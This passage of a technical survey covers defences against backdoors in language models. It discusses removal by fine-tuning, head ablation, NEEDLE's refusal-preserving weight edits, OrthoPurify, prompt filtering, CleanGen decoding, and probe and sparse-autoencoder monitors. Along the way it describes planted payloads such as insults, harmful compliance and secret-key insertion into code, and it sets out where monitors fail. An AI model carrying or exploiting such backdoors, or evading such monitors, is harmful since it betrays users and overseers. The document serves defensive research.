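To explain why some removals transfer, Bouger and colleagues compare what each one changes inside the model. Suppose they want to know whether removing backdoor b′ is like removing backdoor b. They run prompts that contain b's trigger through the model before and after each removal. For every attention head and MLP, they measure how far its output at the last position has moved, usually by cosine distance, and average over the prompts. The Cross Activation Shift Distance, or CASD, is the total difference between the two sets of averages:

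$$\text{CASD}_{b',b} = \sum_{\ell} \left| \bar d^{(\ell)}_{b'} - \bar d^{(\ell)}_{b} \right|$$

where $\bar d^{(\ell)}_{b}$ is the average movement of component ℓ after b's own removal, and $\bar d^{(\ell)}_{b'}$ is its movement after the removal of b′. In an invented example with three components, b is the French backdoor:

| Training | Head 1 | Head 2 | MLP | CASD from French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
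| Remove French | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Remove German | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Remove fixed sentence | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.1 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.0 |

Training the model to ignore the German trigger has nearly the same effect on French-triggered prompts as training it to ignore the French trigger, so it should remove the French backdoor too. Training it to ignore the fixed sentence changes the model in different places, and leaves it no closer to the model trained to ignore French than it was before this training.

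The distance tracks the remaining ASR well. Their rank correlation, which would be 1 if a smaller distance always went with a lower ASR, was 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the two Gaperon models. There seems to be a threshold. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ASR of the French backdoor stayed high until the distance had fallen far enough, then dropped sharply, and every run that suppressed the backdoor ended at a distance below 300. No removal of another backdoor came close enough to the removal of "MY NAME IS BOB" to suppress that backdoor too.

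These correlations probably overstate how informative CASD is. They include many steps from the same training runs, and in a successful run both the distance and the ASR fall during training. Measuring each component's movement differently lowered the correlation for Qwen3-8B from 0.90 to 0.73. CASD also compares only the size of each movement, so two removals that push a head equally far in opposite directions count as identical.

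Another problem is that the measurements use prompts containing b's trigger. Any training that stops the French payload must change the activations on those prompts from ones that lead to French output to ones that lead to English, much as removing French directly does. The small distance may therefore partly reflect the fact that the backdoor has stopped working. Even without this problem, a defender could not use CASD to predict whether an unknown backdoor would survive, because computing it requires knowing that backdoor's trigger and having already removed the backdoor.

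### Planting backdoors in order to remove them

Bouger and colleagues propose using this transfer as a defence. A developer would plant some backdoors during pretraining and remove them later, hoping to remove any planted by an attacker as well. Someone who received a suspect model could also plant backdoors in it and then remove them. Overwrite fine-tuning is always available for this because the defender chooses the triggers.

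The lower-case backdoor in Gaperon-8B is the closest test of using this method on a suspect model, because removing it weakened backdoors that somebody else had planted earlier. But it was one of six backdoors, and the paper doesn't single out any of the other five as having this effect. A defender who had planted only a fixed-sentence or change-of-mood backdoor might have gained little. Planting and removing many kinds would presumably work better, but each run in the study removed only one.

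*Backdoor Collapse* and BD-VAX give the idea some support, since both use planted backdoors to eliminate unknown ones and both achieved low ASRs. BD-VAX cut the ASR of one fixed insult in Llama-2-7B from 59% to 2.5%. This shows that fixed sentences are not always resistant, although the planted backdoors included similar insults.

In one test of BD-VAX, Li and Kim chose channels only by whether the invented backdoors changed them in the same direction, and a refusal backdoor kept an ASR of 77%. When they chose channels only by the size of the changes, the ASR fell to 10%. Invented backdoors seem useful mainly because they show which channels change most when someone plants a backdoor. Using more than five brought little further improvement.

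*Plato's Form* describes a similar method, which builds a "prototype" of a backdoor from pairs of clean and deliberately backdoored models, then suppresses whatever matches it in a suspect model. Its experiments on two models include backdoors without an explicit trigger and attackers who adapt to the defence. It reports a better balance between attack success rate and capability than six other methods. Clean models lose little capability, which matters to a service that would process many of them. The evidence for all these methods supports the proposal only indirectly, because none of it shows that training the model to ignore the planted triggers helps the defender.

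No model in Bouger and colleagues' study had more than about 8 billion parameters, and only Llama-3.1-8B learned all eight backdoors well. A short program could recognise every payload within 25 tokens. The researchers did not test insecure code or compliance with harmful requests as payloads, or triggers based on a topic or writing style. They measured the attack success rate only during and immediately after removal, so the suppressed backdoors might return under later training, as they did after pirate training. They also warn that an attacker could design a backdoor whose removal requires unusual changes, so that removing the defender's own backdoor would not affect it.

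A defender can also plant a backdoor and keep it as protection against the attacker's. *P2P* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this when fine-tuning a model on data that may be poisoned. Suppose the task is to label film reviews 0 for negative or 1 for positive, and an attacker has tied a trigger to 0. The defender copies part of the dataset, adds a protective phrase to each copied review, and changes the labels to 2 for negative and 3 for positive. After training on the original and copied examples together, the defender adds the phrase to every input and accepts only 2 or 3 as an answer, which rules out the 0 that the attacker's trigger still favours.

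On film reviews, this reduced the attack success rate of various attacks from about 100% to between 0.3% and 14%, and accuracy rose slightly. Some of the remaining successes are probably ordinary errors, since a model with 96% accuracy will sometimes call a positive review negative without any trigger. For tasks with longer answers, Zhao and colleagues train the model to begin its answer with a set prefix whenever the protective phrase is present. The training data still includes the attacker's examples, so the original backdoor would presumably still work on anyone who runs the model without the phrase.

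## Removing a backdoor by editing the weights

Further training changes weights throughout a model, including many unrelated to the backdoor. A defender who knew which parts of the network turn the trigger into the payload could edit only those parts, which would take little computation. Earlier attempts removed whole components of the network. More recent ones remove a single direction from the components' outputs.

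### Cutting out components

Lamparth and Reuel made an early attempt on language models in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) so that the phrase "albert and james" led to abusive text. To find the parts responsible, they took one attention module or MLP at a time and replaced its output with its average over prompts without the trigger, so that the module could no longer pass on whether the trigger was present. The MLPs in the early layers mattered most, and replacing the outputs of modules beyond the eighth of the 24 layers had little effect.

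The backdoor was weak to begin with. On triggered prompts, a classifier gave the model's output an average toxicity probability of 0.29. Replacing the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 with their averages lowered this to 0.12. Lamparth and Reuel then put a crude substitute in place of each of those MLPs:

$$f(h) = \sigma_1 (a_1\cdot h)\,a_1 + \sigma_2 (a_2\cdot h)\,a_2$$

Here h is the vector that enters the MLP, a₁ and a₂ are the two directions along which the MLP's output varies most, and σ₁ and σ₂ are adjustable. Changing the two σs moved the toxicity score between 0.19 and 0.07, so these MLPs evidently carried much of the backdoor. The edit also raised the model's prediction error from 3.25 to 3.34, which makes its perplexity about 9% higher.

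Another of their experiments suggests that a backdoor's location is partly an accident of training. When they froze a single MLP before fine-tuning on the poisoned data, the resulting backdoor scored only 0.12 to 0.14, whether the frozen MLP was in layer 2 or layer 22. The redundancy Li and Kim found in a Llama model twenty times larger also suggests that a backdoor need not have a single location.

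In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked at attention heads instead. They planted three backdoors in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The first makes the model mislabel news articles, the second makes it comply with harmful requests, and the third makes it reply "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." to any request that begins with "Current year: 2024". They ranked the heads by activation patching, as Lasnier and colleagues did. A head scored highly if inserting its average output from triggered prompts made the payload more likely on clean prompts. Most heads had almost no effect.

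They then tried two interventions. The first switched off the 32 heads with the largest effects, about 3% of the total. A defender can make this permanent by setting those heads' output weights to zero. The second summed the 32 averages into a "backdoor vector" and subtracted it from the activations at one position in one layer while the model ran. The table gives the attack success rates, with the vector results taken from the best layer. The last column gives the rates for vectors built from randomly chosen heads.

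| Model and payload | No intervention | 32 heads off | Vector subtracted | Random vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, wrong label | 100% | 9.7% | 1.6% | 92.3% |
| Llama, fixed refusal | 100% | 69.5% | 4.7% | 89.8% |
| Llama, harmful compliance | 75.8% | 3.5% | 0.4% | 71.4% |
| Qwen, wrong label | 91.9% | 30.7% | 0% | 89.7% |
| Qwen, fixed refusal | 100% | 90.6% | 25.0% | 93.4% |
| Qwen, harmful compliance | 78.9% | 54.3% | 55.9% | 73.1% |

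According to both the abstract and *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the version of the paper presented at ICML 2026, switching off about 3% of the heads cuts the ASR by over 90%. The reduction was that large for only two of the six backdoors, both in Llama. Subtracting the vector worked better, and the random vectors show that the effect is specific to the chosen heads.

The two studies of single heads got different results. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, switching off the top head never lowered the ASR by more than 15 points, while *Backdoor Collapse* reports drops of 38% to 60% from changing individual heads in the most important layers. *Backdoor Collapse* made each head attend equally to all earlier tokens instead of deleting its output, and it used other backdoors. Either difference could explain why the results differ.

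### Judging the repair by useful answers

Yu and colleagues counted the fixed-refusal payload as successful only if the response contained the exact sentence. They did not measure how their interventions affected ordinary tasks. In 2026, another researcher reproduced their results for this payload and then looked at what the repaired models wrote instead.

In Llama with 32 attention heads switched off, the attack success rate (ASR) fell to 65%. But 58 of the 256 responses were variations such as "We are sorry", and about 99% of all responses still refused the request. Subtracting the vector at layer 20 gave the lowest ASR of any layer, below 5%, but 69.5% of the responses were "Sorry. I can not help with that."

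The researcher used a language model to sort every response into one of four categories: good, strange, wrong or refused. Its labels agreed with the researcher's own on 256 of 280 responses, and about half of the disagreements turned out to be the human's mistakes. The categories give a behavioural attack success rate:

$$\text{behavioural ASR} = 1 - \frac{\text{share of good answers on triggered prompts after the repair}}{\text{share of good answers expected without the trigger}}$$

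A perfect repair scores 0, even if the model is mediocre, because the score compares the model with its own usual performance. Subtracting the vector lowered Llama's score from 100% to 53.6% (1 − 30.47/65.63), a reduction of about 46 points, compared with 95 points when measured by ordinary ASR. Qwen's score fell to 72.0% (1 − 20.70/73.83), a reduction of 28 points, compared with 75 by ordinary ASR.

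Those figures are for the layer where subtracting the vector produced the most good answers, which a defender would not have identified from the ordinary ASR. In Llama, this was layer 11, where subtraction produced about ten times as many good answers as at layer 20. Choosing the layer by ASR would have made the model worse for no benefit.

Switching off heads also damaged the answers to ordinary prompts. In Qwen, the damage began with two heads switched off, before the backdoor had weakened noticeably, and the model started to refuse harmless requests. In Llama, the only setting that affected the backdoor also made ordinary answers worse. This damage would be expected if the model also uses these heads for other tasks, as Lasnier and colleagues found for language-switching backdoors.

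The re-evaluation covers only one payload, refusal, which is unusually easy to rephrase. A wrong label on a news article has fewer near-equivalents. But the scoring rule for harmful compliance has a similar weakness, because it counts any response containing a refusal phrase as a success for the defence, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

### Removing one direction

NEEDLE, the method Kim and colleagues propose, leaves every component in place and removes only the part of its output that points in one direction, whereas switching off a head removes everything the head does. Each layer of a language model adds the outputs of its attention module and its MLP to a running vector, called the residual stream. Each module's last step is to multiply by a weight matrix W. If every output of W is orthogonal to a direction b, that module can no longer push the residual stream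 along b.

To estimate the direction for a backdoor, NEEDLE runs 100 prompts with and without the trigger. At each layer it averages the activations over the tokens of the responses, giving μᵗ for triggered prompts and μᵒ for ordinary ones, and computes

$$\delta = \mu^t - \mu^o, \qquad \tilde b = \delta - \frac{\mu^o\cdot\delta}{\lVert\mu^o\rVert^2}\,\mu^o, \qquad b = \frac{\tilde b}{\lVert\tilde b\rVert}$$

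The second step removes the part of the difference that points the same way as ordinary activations, and the third scales the result to length 1. The choice of tokens matters a lot. A simplified version of the method left Gemma's ASR at 100% when the direction was taken from the last token of the prompt, compared with 5.5% when it was averaged over the whole response.

Kim and colleagues also looked for the words closest to each direction. For a backdoor that makes the model write "You are stupid!", these included "stupid" and "idiot". For one that inserts a secret key into code, they included "KEY" and "SECRET", along with pieces of the trigger "BadMagic". Each direction is therefore specific to its attack. It might still have legitimate uses, such as writing an angry character's dialogue, which the benchmarks hardly test.

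The simplest edit replaces W with W − b(bᵀW). When Kim and colleagues tried this on a Gemma model with the insult backdoor, the ASR fell from 100% to 5.5%, but the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by 14 percentage points because of the overlap with refusal described earlier.

### Protecting refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusal involves more than one direction in a model's activations. Researchers have often treated it as a single direction, computed by comparing activations on refused and answered requests. Kim and colleagues' tests support the paper's claim. Their backdoored Gemma refused 95% of a set of harmful requests. Removing the main refusal direction from its activations at one layer lowered this to 48%, removing three other directions instead lowered it to 27%, and removing all four lowered it to 18%. Random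 changes of the same size lowered it less, to between 56% and 81%.

NEEDLE therefore protects all four. It gets the main direction from 100 refused and 100 answered harmful requests, and the other three from the largest remaining differences between pairs of these responses. The four directions are perpendicular, have length 1 and form the columns of a matrix R. The edit is

$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}, \qquad u = (I - RR^{\top})\,b$$

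The vector u is b minus its projection onto the span of the refusal directions. Because u has no refusal component, subtracting any multiple of it from W's output leaves the refusal part of that output unchanged. The amount subtracted makes the output's component along b exactly zero, because bᵀu equals ‖u‖².

Two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0), the backdoor direction is b = (0.6, 0.8), and one column of W is w = (1, 1). Then u = (0, 0.8), ‖u‖² = 0.64 and b·w = 1.4, so the new column is

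$$w' = (1, 1) - \frac{1.4}{0.64}\,(0, 0.8) = (1, -0.75)$$

The refusal component is still 1, and the backdoor component is 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0. A second backdoor direction, closer to refusal, gives a very different result:

| Backdoor direction b | After the simple edit | After NEEDLE's edit |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.16, −0.12) | (1, −0.75) |
| (0.96, 0.28) | (−0.19, 0.65) | (1, −3.43) |

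The simple edit removes most of the refusal component in the first case and reverses its sign in the second. NEEDLE preserves it in both, but in the second case it has to change the other component from 1 to −3.43. In general, NEEDLE's edit is 1/√(1 − s²) times as large as the simple one, where s is the cosine similarity between b and the span of the refusal directions. If b lay in that span, u would be zero and no edit could meet both conditions.

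The measured overlap depends heavily on the payload. These are averages over the edited layers:

| Payload | Gemma, main refusal direction | Gemma, all four | Qwen, main refusal direction | Qwen, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret key in code | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Insult | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Planted refusal | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

For comparison, a random direction in a 2,560-dimensional space, the size both models use, would have an overlap of about 0.04 with any four chosen directions. An overlap of 0.17 makes NEEDLE's edit less than 2% larger than the simple edit, while an overlap of 0.86 would make it about twice as large.

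When a backdoor makes the model refuse, comparing triggered with ordinary responses mostly measures the difference between refusing and answering. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate b by running the model's ordinary answer to each prompt through the model twice, once after the prompt with the trigger and once after the prompt without it. The response is identical in both runs, so any difference between them comes from the trigger.

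The overlap between insults and refusal is harder to explain. One possibility is that both are ways of not doing what the user asked.

NEEDLE edits layers 12 to 34 in order. Each edit changes the activations that reach later layers, so the refusal components can drift even though each edit on its own preserves them. After editing each layer, NEEDLE measures this drift on a set of harmful and harmless prompts and fits a small correction to the MLP's output matrix, constrained to add nothing along b.

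On the Gemma model with the insult backdoor, harmful answers rose by 11.6 points when the edit protected only the main refusal direction, and by 5.8 points when it protected all four directions and included the correction. Without the correction, the increase was 6.7 points, a difference of only six or seven prompts out of 749, so most of the improvement came from the extra directions. Editing every layer eliminated the payload and increased harmful answers by only 2.1 points, but it reduced capability by 4%.

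### NEEDLE against four training methods

Kim and colleagues planted six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models. Each backdoor paired one of the three payloads with one of two triggers, the word "BadMagic" or a statement of the current year. They compared NEEDLE with ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples, overwrite fine-tuning, CROW (which penalises abrupt changes between layers) and BD-VAX (which resets the channels most changed by planted backdoors). The table shows averages over the six backdoors. A negative capability loss means benchmark scores rose, and the harmful answers column gives the change in percentage points.

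| Model | Defence | ASR | Capability loss | Harmful answers | KL (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | None | 99.5% | – | – | – |
| | NEEDLE | 1.7% | 0.5% | +4.0 | 0.03 |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.3% | −0.8% | +1.4 | 0.54 |
| | Overwrite fine-tuning | 29.4% | −0.7% | +6.0 | 0.50 |
| | CROW | 5.0% | 14.8% | +19.8 | 0.64 |
| | BD-VAX | 37.6% | −1.6% | +6.5 | 0.73 |
| Qwen | None | 99.1% | – | – | – |
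| | NEEDLE | 5.0% | 0.7% | −3.7 | 0.11 |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.4% | −2.0% | −2.4 | 0.57 |
| | Overwrite fine-tuning | 29.6% | −1.9% | +3.4 | 0.55 |
| | CROW | 63.3% | 4.5% | +3.6 | 0.38 |
| | BD-VAX | 27.8% | −3.9% | +1.4 | 0.69 |

NEEDLE had the lowest average attack success rate on both models and changed the output probabilities far less than any other method. The training methods other than CROW scored slightly better than NEEDLE on benchmarks, probably because their clean examples repaired some of the damage from poisoning, which NEEDLE does not repair.

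The averages for harmful answers are less reliable. The drop of 3.7 points on Qwen comes mostly from one insult backdoor, where the rate of harmful answers fell from 57% to 28%. Across the other five backdoors, the rate rose by 1.2 points on average. Planting an insult backdoor had also made the models much less safe before any repair. The two affected Gemma models answered 48% and 64% of harmful requests at that stage.

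Only overwrite fine-tuning had the same knowledge of the trigger as NEEDLE, so it is the fairest comparison, and the results by payload make it look much better than its average. These are the ASRs after each defence, averaged over the two triggers:

| Defence | Insult, Gemma | Insult, Qwen | Planted refusal, Gemma | Planted refusal, Qwen | Secret key, Gemma | Secret key, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
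| NEEDLE | 1.8% | 1.5% | 3.3% | 13.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.3% | 1.8% | 100% | 95.8% | 96.5% | 98.8% |
| Overwrite fine-tuning | 0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| CROW | 0.8% | 5.5% | 13.0% | 93.0% | 1.3% | 91.3% |
| BD-VAX | 7.8% | 1.0% | 84.0% | 28.8% | 21.0% | 53.5% |

Overwrite fine-tuning nearly eliminated the insults and the planted refusals, with a lower ASR than NEEDLE on both. Its poor average comes entirely from the backdoor that inserts a key into code, and the choice of training data probably explains that. This backdoor works only if the prompt contains the trigger and asks for code. The attacker had already trained the model to answer triggered prompts about other subjects normally. For overwrite fine-tuning, Kim and colleagues used 100 general instructions with the trigger added, most of which probably never activated the backdoor. They estimated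 NEEDLE's direction from coding prompts. Overwrite fine-tuning might have worked as well as NEEDLE on this backdoor if it had used coding prompts too.

NEEDLE's advantage over overwriting is clearer in their side effects. For planted refusals, overwriting raised the rate of harmful answers by 12 to 19 points, while NEEDLE raised it by 2 to 9. Overwriting has this effect because a model trained to ignore one kind of refusal also refuses less in general. Planted refusals were also the hardest payload for NEEDLE to remove, with an ASR of up to 15.5% on Qwen, as expected given their overlap with ordinary refusals.

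The complete success on code may not extend to other payloads, because the payload tested was always the same line, which sets a variable called PRIVATE_API_KEY to a fixed value. A backdoor that writes a different security flaw for every program might not have a single direction. In these tests, the models kept their ability to program, and no score on a benchmark of 500 short programming tasks changed by more than 1.2 points.

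NEEDLE also worked in three further models, all with the insult payload and the "BadMagic" trigger:

| Model | How the backdoor was planted | ASR before | ASR after | Harmful answers | KL (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 12 billion parameters | LoRA | 100% | 0.5% | 0 | 0.01 |
| Gemma, 4 billion | all weights | 100% | 5.0% | +1.3 | 0.01 |
| Qwen, 4 billion | all weights | 100% | 2.0% | +2.5 | 0.01 |

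A low-rank adapter might have confined the backdoor to a few directions from the start, so the results for backdoors trained into all the weights are a useful check. Evidently one direction is often enough even without that restriction. The low KL divergences are less informative because the attacker's data for these three models included 1,500 extra examples of ordinary answers and proper refusals, so these backdoors may have been more cleanly separated from the models' other behavior than the original insult backdoors were.

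### What the defender has to know

NEEDLE requires knowing the trigger and where in the prompt to insert it. A defender who knows this could instead delete the trigger from incoming prompts, and in Khilar's experiments an edit aimed at the trigger's token did no better than such a filter. Kim and colleagues did not compare NEEDLE with a filter. Unlike a filter, NEEDLE's edit protects anyone who copies the model. It might also cover variants of the trigger that a filter would miss, if they push the activations along the same direction, but nobody has tested this.

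Kim and colleagues suggest combining NEEDLE with a method that recovers triggers. Microsoft's scanner often returns only a fragment of the trigger, but that might be enough if the fragment reliably produces the payload. More importantly, Kim and colleagues did not train the repaired models further to see whether the backdoor comes back, so their results show that NEEDLE suppresses the backdoor but don't establish that it removes it. NEEDLE leaves the first eleven layers unchanged, so the model may still detect the trigger there, and later training might reconnect it to the payload.

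A defender who doesn't know the trigger could try a direction computed from a different backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues took the difference between triggered and clean activations for one backdoor and used it to steer models with other backdoors. This lowered the ASR of planted refusals by 77% and of a fixed threatening sentence by 62%, but had no effect on a backdoor that misclassifies the sentiment of a text. The effects of internal features they found with a sparse autoencoder also varied by backdoor. One feature lowered the ASR by 96% for the misclassifying backdoor and 44% for planted refusals. Another lowered it by 98% for harmful compliance but had no effect on those two backdoors. These experiments changed activations while the model ran, but a defender could remove the same directions from the weights. The results suggest that a direction from one backdoor would work against some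 unknown backdoors, but the defender couldn't tell in advance which ones.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, find the direction from the weights instead. Their method, OrthoPurify, needs the original model from before the suspect fine-tuning and a few clean examples, but not the trigger. The defender fine-tunes the original model on the clean examples for 2 to 16 steps, which is far too few to learn the task but enough to show the directions in which ordinary training moves the weights. The defender then compares the five strongest directions of this clean change with the five strongest in the suspect model's change, ΔW. In the image question-answering models they tested, most directions matched to within 30 degrees, but one was more than 70 degrees away from anything in the clean change.

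OrthoPurify treats every direction beyond 50 degrees as part of the backdoor and removes it:

$$W' = W - \Delta W\, D D^{\top}$$

where the columns of D are the suspicious directions. Only the changes made during fine-tuning are at risk, because the edit subtracts part of ΔW and leaves the original weights alone. Yang and colleagues report an ASR near zero against six kinds of attack, with little or no loss on the task.

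The method depends on the clean examples covering everything the suspect model legitimately learned. If the developer also taught the model a second skill that the examples don't include, the direction for that skill could be as far from the clean change as a backdoor's, and OrthoPurify would remove it too. Yang and colleagues' attacks all used the same fixed sentence as the payload and trained the model on a single task, which makes the backdoor relatively easy to separate from the rest of the training.

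## Stopping a backdoor in use without changing the model

Most of the repairs described so far risk some permanent loss of capability. A defender can avoid that risk by leaving the weights unchanged and intervening while the model runs. This requires extra computation on every request and, depending on the method, can change the prompt, alter the answer or raise a false alarm.

### Cleaning the prompt

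The simplest defence deletes suspicious words before the prompt reaches the model. ONION (2021), which Mahmoud and colleagues cite as an early example, looks for words that don't fit the surrounding text. A small separate language model computes the perplexity of the whole prompt x, then computes it again with each word w_i left out:

$$f_i = \text{PPL}(x) - \text{PPL}(x \setminus w_i)$$

A large f_i means the prompt reads much more naturally without that word. In an invented example, "Write a BadMagic poem about joy" might have a perplexity of 900, which falls to 60 without "BadMagic" but only to 850 without "joy", so the filter would delete "BadMagic" and keep "joy". A 200-word prompt takes 201 evaluations by the small model. Rare surnames and variable names in code can also have a large f_i, so the filter will damage some ordinary prompts.

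Deleting words from the prompt works only on triggers that look out of place, so it misses "Current year: 2024", which is ordinary English. A trigger made of several rare words is also hard to remove, because the prompt still reads oddly after any one of them is deleted.

In paraphrasing, a second model rewrites the whole prompt, or translates it into another language and back, before the suspect model answers it. This should eliminate most triggers that are odd strings, and it might also neutralise those based on slang or a bureaucratic tone. But the meaning stays the same, so a backdoor that activates whenever Elon Musk comes up would still activate. Paraphrasing also adds a round of text generation to each request, and it spoils prompts whose exact wording matters, such as code to debug.

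A service can also test the prompt before answering it. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey, describes a black-box method called BEAT for backdoors that switch off refusals. The trigger in such a backdoor affects harmful requests differently from harmless ones. BEAT sends a pair of test queries, compares statistics of the two responses, and blocks or flags the user's request if the statistics diverge sharply. Each request requires at least two extra queries. BEAT would probably miss a trigger for insecure code, since that kind of trigger doesn't affect refusals.

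### Checking each token against a second model

Other defences let the prompt through and intervene in the answer. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, compare the suspect model's probability for each token it writes with the probability that a reference model gives the same token:

$$s_t = \frac{P(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})}{P^{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})}$$

If this suspicion score is 20 or more, CleanGen discards the token and the reference model chooses another. Suppose the trigger makes the suspect model write "pwned" with probability 0.95, and the reference model gives that token a probability of 0.001. The score is 0.95 / 0.001 = 950, so CleanGen replaces the token. Since the suspect model's probability can't exceed 1, CleanGen can only discard tokens to which the reference model gives a probability of 0.05 or less.

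To save time, the suspect model writes k tokens before the reference checks them all in a single pass. If one is suspicious, CleanGen also discards everything after it. Suppose each token has a chance q of being replaced and a pass through either model takes equally long. Each round then takes k + 1 passes and produces (1 − (1 − q)ᵏ)/q tokens on average, so generation takes

$$\frac{(k+1)\,q}{1-(1-q)^k}$$

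times as long as it would without the defence. With the measured q of 0.089, this gives 2.0 for k = 1, 1.43 for k = 4 and 2.21 for k = 20. The measured averages were 1.85, 1.30 and 1.93. The table shows the results with k = 4 on five backdoored models of 7 billion parameters, with MT-Bench again measuring the quality of conversation.

| Payload | ASR before | ASR with CleanGen | MT-Bench before | MT-Bench with CleanGen | Generation time |
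|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered sentiment | 35% | 2% | 5.08 | 5.11 | 1.50× |
| Fixed line of code | 45% | 0% | 5.02 | 5.14 | 1.30× |
| Favouring a brand | 20% | 0% | 6.10 | 6.09 | 1.21× |
| Harmful answers, several turns | 65% | 2% | 6.31 | 6.30 | 1.19× |
| Harmful answers, single turn | 77% | 3% | 5.81 | 5.77 | 1.32× |

On ordinary prompts, CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of the tokens. By comparison, pruning and then fine-tuning the models brought the attack success rate to between 0% and 12%, but lowered MT-Bench scores by 0.9 to 2.3 points.

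The reference model can have a backdoor too, as long as it differs from the suspect model's. When Li and colleagues used three of the backdoored models as references for one another, the attack success rate never exceeded 5%. Both models must divide text into the same tokens, and the defender has to keep both in memory.

The loss of quality was small, but it may be larger for stronger models. Li and colleagues describe the reference as less capable than the suspect model, but they built their references from models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, so none was smaller than the model it checked. A strong model often assigns a high probability to a correct step in a proof or a program when a much weaker reference assigns it a low one, and CleanGen would then replace a good token with a worse one.

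Programmers often write insecure code by accident, so a reference model may give the insecure version of a line a probability of 10% or 20%. That is above the 5% limit, so CleanGen would let it through. The table doesn't test this case, because its code payload was `print("pwned!")`, which any sensible reference model would give a very low probability.

A related method, Decayed Contrastive Decoding, needs no second model. It compares the final layer's token probabilities with those from a middle layer and lowers the probability of tokens that are likely only in the final layers. *Rethinking Reasoning* justifies this on the grounds that backdoor effects are strongest in the final layers. That fits the language-switching backdoor in Gaperon-8B, where a block in the last layer had the largest effect, but it may not hold for other backdoors.

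### Steering the activations

Steering adds a vector to the activations at each step of generation to push the model away from the payload. This vector is hard to find without knowing the trigger. Zhong, Xu and Naseem (2026), in *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation*, use the fact that two prompts can contain the same harmless content in different proportions even if the backdoor affects both. In the simplest case, their activations might be 0.7g + p and 0.3g + p, where g is the harmless content and p is the backdoor's effect. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 0.4g, a direction towards normal behaviour that contains none of p.

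Zhong and colleagues report that this can work better than steering with a direction computed from a safety dataset, and that it doesn't need such a dataset or a second model. Kim and colleagues object to this whole kind of defence because it adds computation to every answer, whereas an edit to the weights adds none once it is made.

Subtracting a direction may do little to stop a backdoor's payload, even when adding it reliably produces that payload. Mahmoud and colleagues tested a direction that separates aligned from misaligned answers. Adding it on clean prompts produced the payload 99% to 100% of the time for three of six backdoors, but subtracting it on triggered prompts lowered the ASR by at most 44%, and by only 4% for planted refusals.

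### Anthropic's probes

A monitor changes neither the prompt nor the answer. It only raises an alarm, and the operator decides what to do. Anthropic described a very simple one in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), using the backdoored models from its earlier experiments. The method has three steps:

1. Write a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by the answer "yes", and a copy followed by "no". Run both through the model and record the activations at the last token in a middle layer.
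2. Subtract the second set of activations from the first to get a direction v.
3. For each new prompt x, compute the score v · h(x), where h(x) is the activation vector at the prompt's last token. Flag the prompt if the score is high.

Neither text contains the trigger or the payload. For one pair, built from "Are you a helpful AI?", the probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with an AUC of 99.3%. Probes built from several similar questions also exceeded 99%. The probe requires only one extra dot product and can flag a prompt before the model writes anything. The model answers non-coding questions containing the year 2024 normally, and the probe gave them low scores, so it wasn't simply reacting to the year.

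The controls partly explain why such a crude method works. The same probe found no difference in a version of Claude without the backdoor, but the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3% on the backdoored model. About 45% of the way through the network, the trigger's presence was the largest source of variation among coding questions, a signal that almost any reasonable method would find. Anthropic's researchers suspect that their way of planting the backdoor may have created this signal, and they don't know whether a model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour would show a similar one.

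Bullwinkel and colleagues criticise probes for needing prompts that activate the backdoor. Anthropic's probe can be built without such prompts, but someone who has just downloaded a model would learn little from it until a triggered prompt arrives. The probe is therefore suited to monitoring a model in use rather than scanning it beforehand.

### Backdoors the monitor was not built for

Later tests on other planted backdoors had much weaker results. Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt Anthropic's probe with 50 yes-or-no questions and tried it on six backdoors in each of six open models. The average AUC per model was between 0.40 and 0.67, where guessing gives 0.5. Individual results ranged from 0.11 to 0.85. The lowest came from a model that refuses to help unless the prompt contains a password. Because that trigger restores normal behaviour, a low probe score on triggered prompts is arguably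 correct. These models were smaller than Claude and had learned their backdoors through adapters, which may explain some of the gap.

Their own monitor uses ten features from a sparse autoencoder. They chose the features and trained a classifier on a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, then applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. With the better of two classifier types chosen for each model, it averaged between 0.60 and 0.81 across all the backdoors, including the one used for training. Excluding that backdoor, the averages are 0.56 to 0.79, which is better than chance but too weak to block requests automatically.

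The classifier did no better than chance (0.52) on a backdoor planted by editing the weights directly. The features it uses also barely responded to an inductive backdoor, in which a date in 2027 made the model favour Israel in unrelated answers. Two features controlled that behaviour, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israeli subjects. Training a monitor on other backdoors would give no reason to include them.

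### Looking for anything unusual

An anomaly detector doesn't need examples of any backdoor. It learns what activations look like on trusted prompts and flags whatever differs. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

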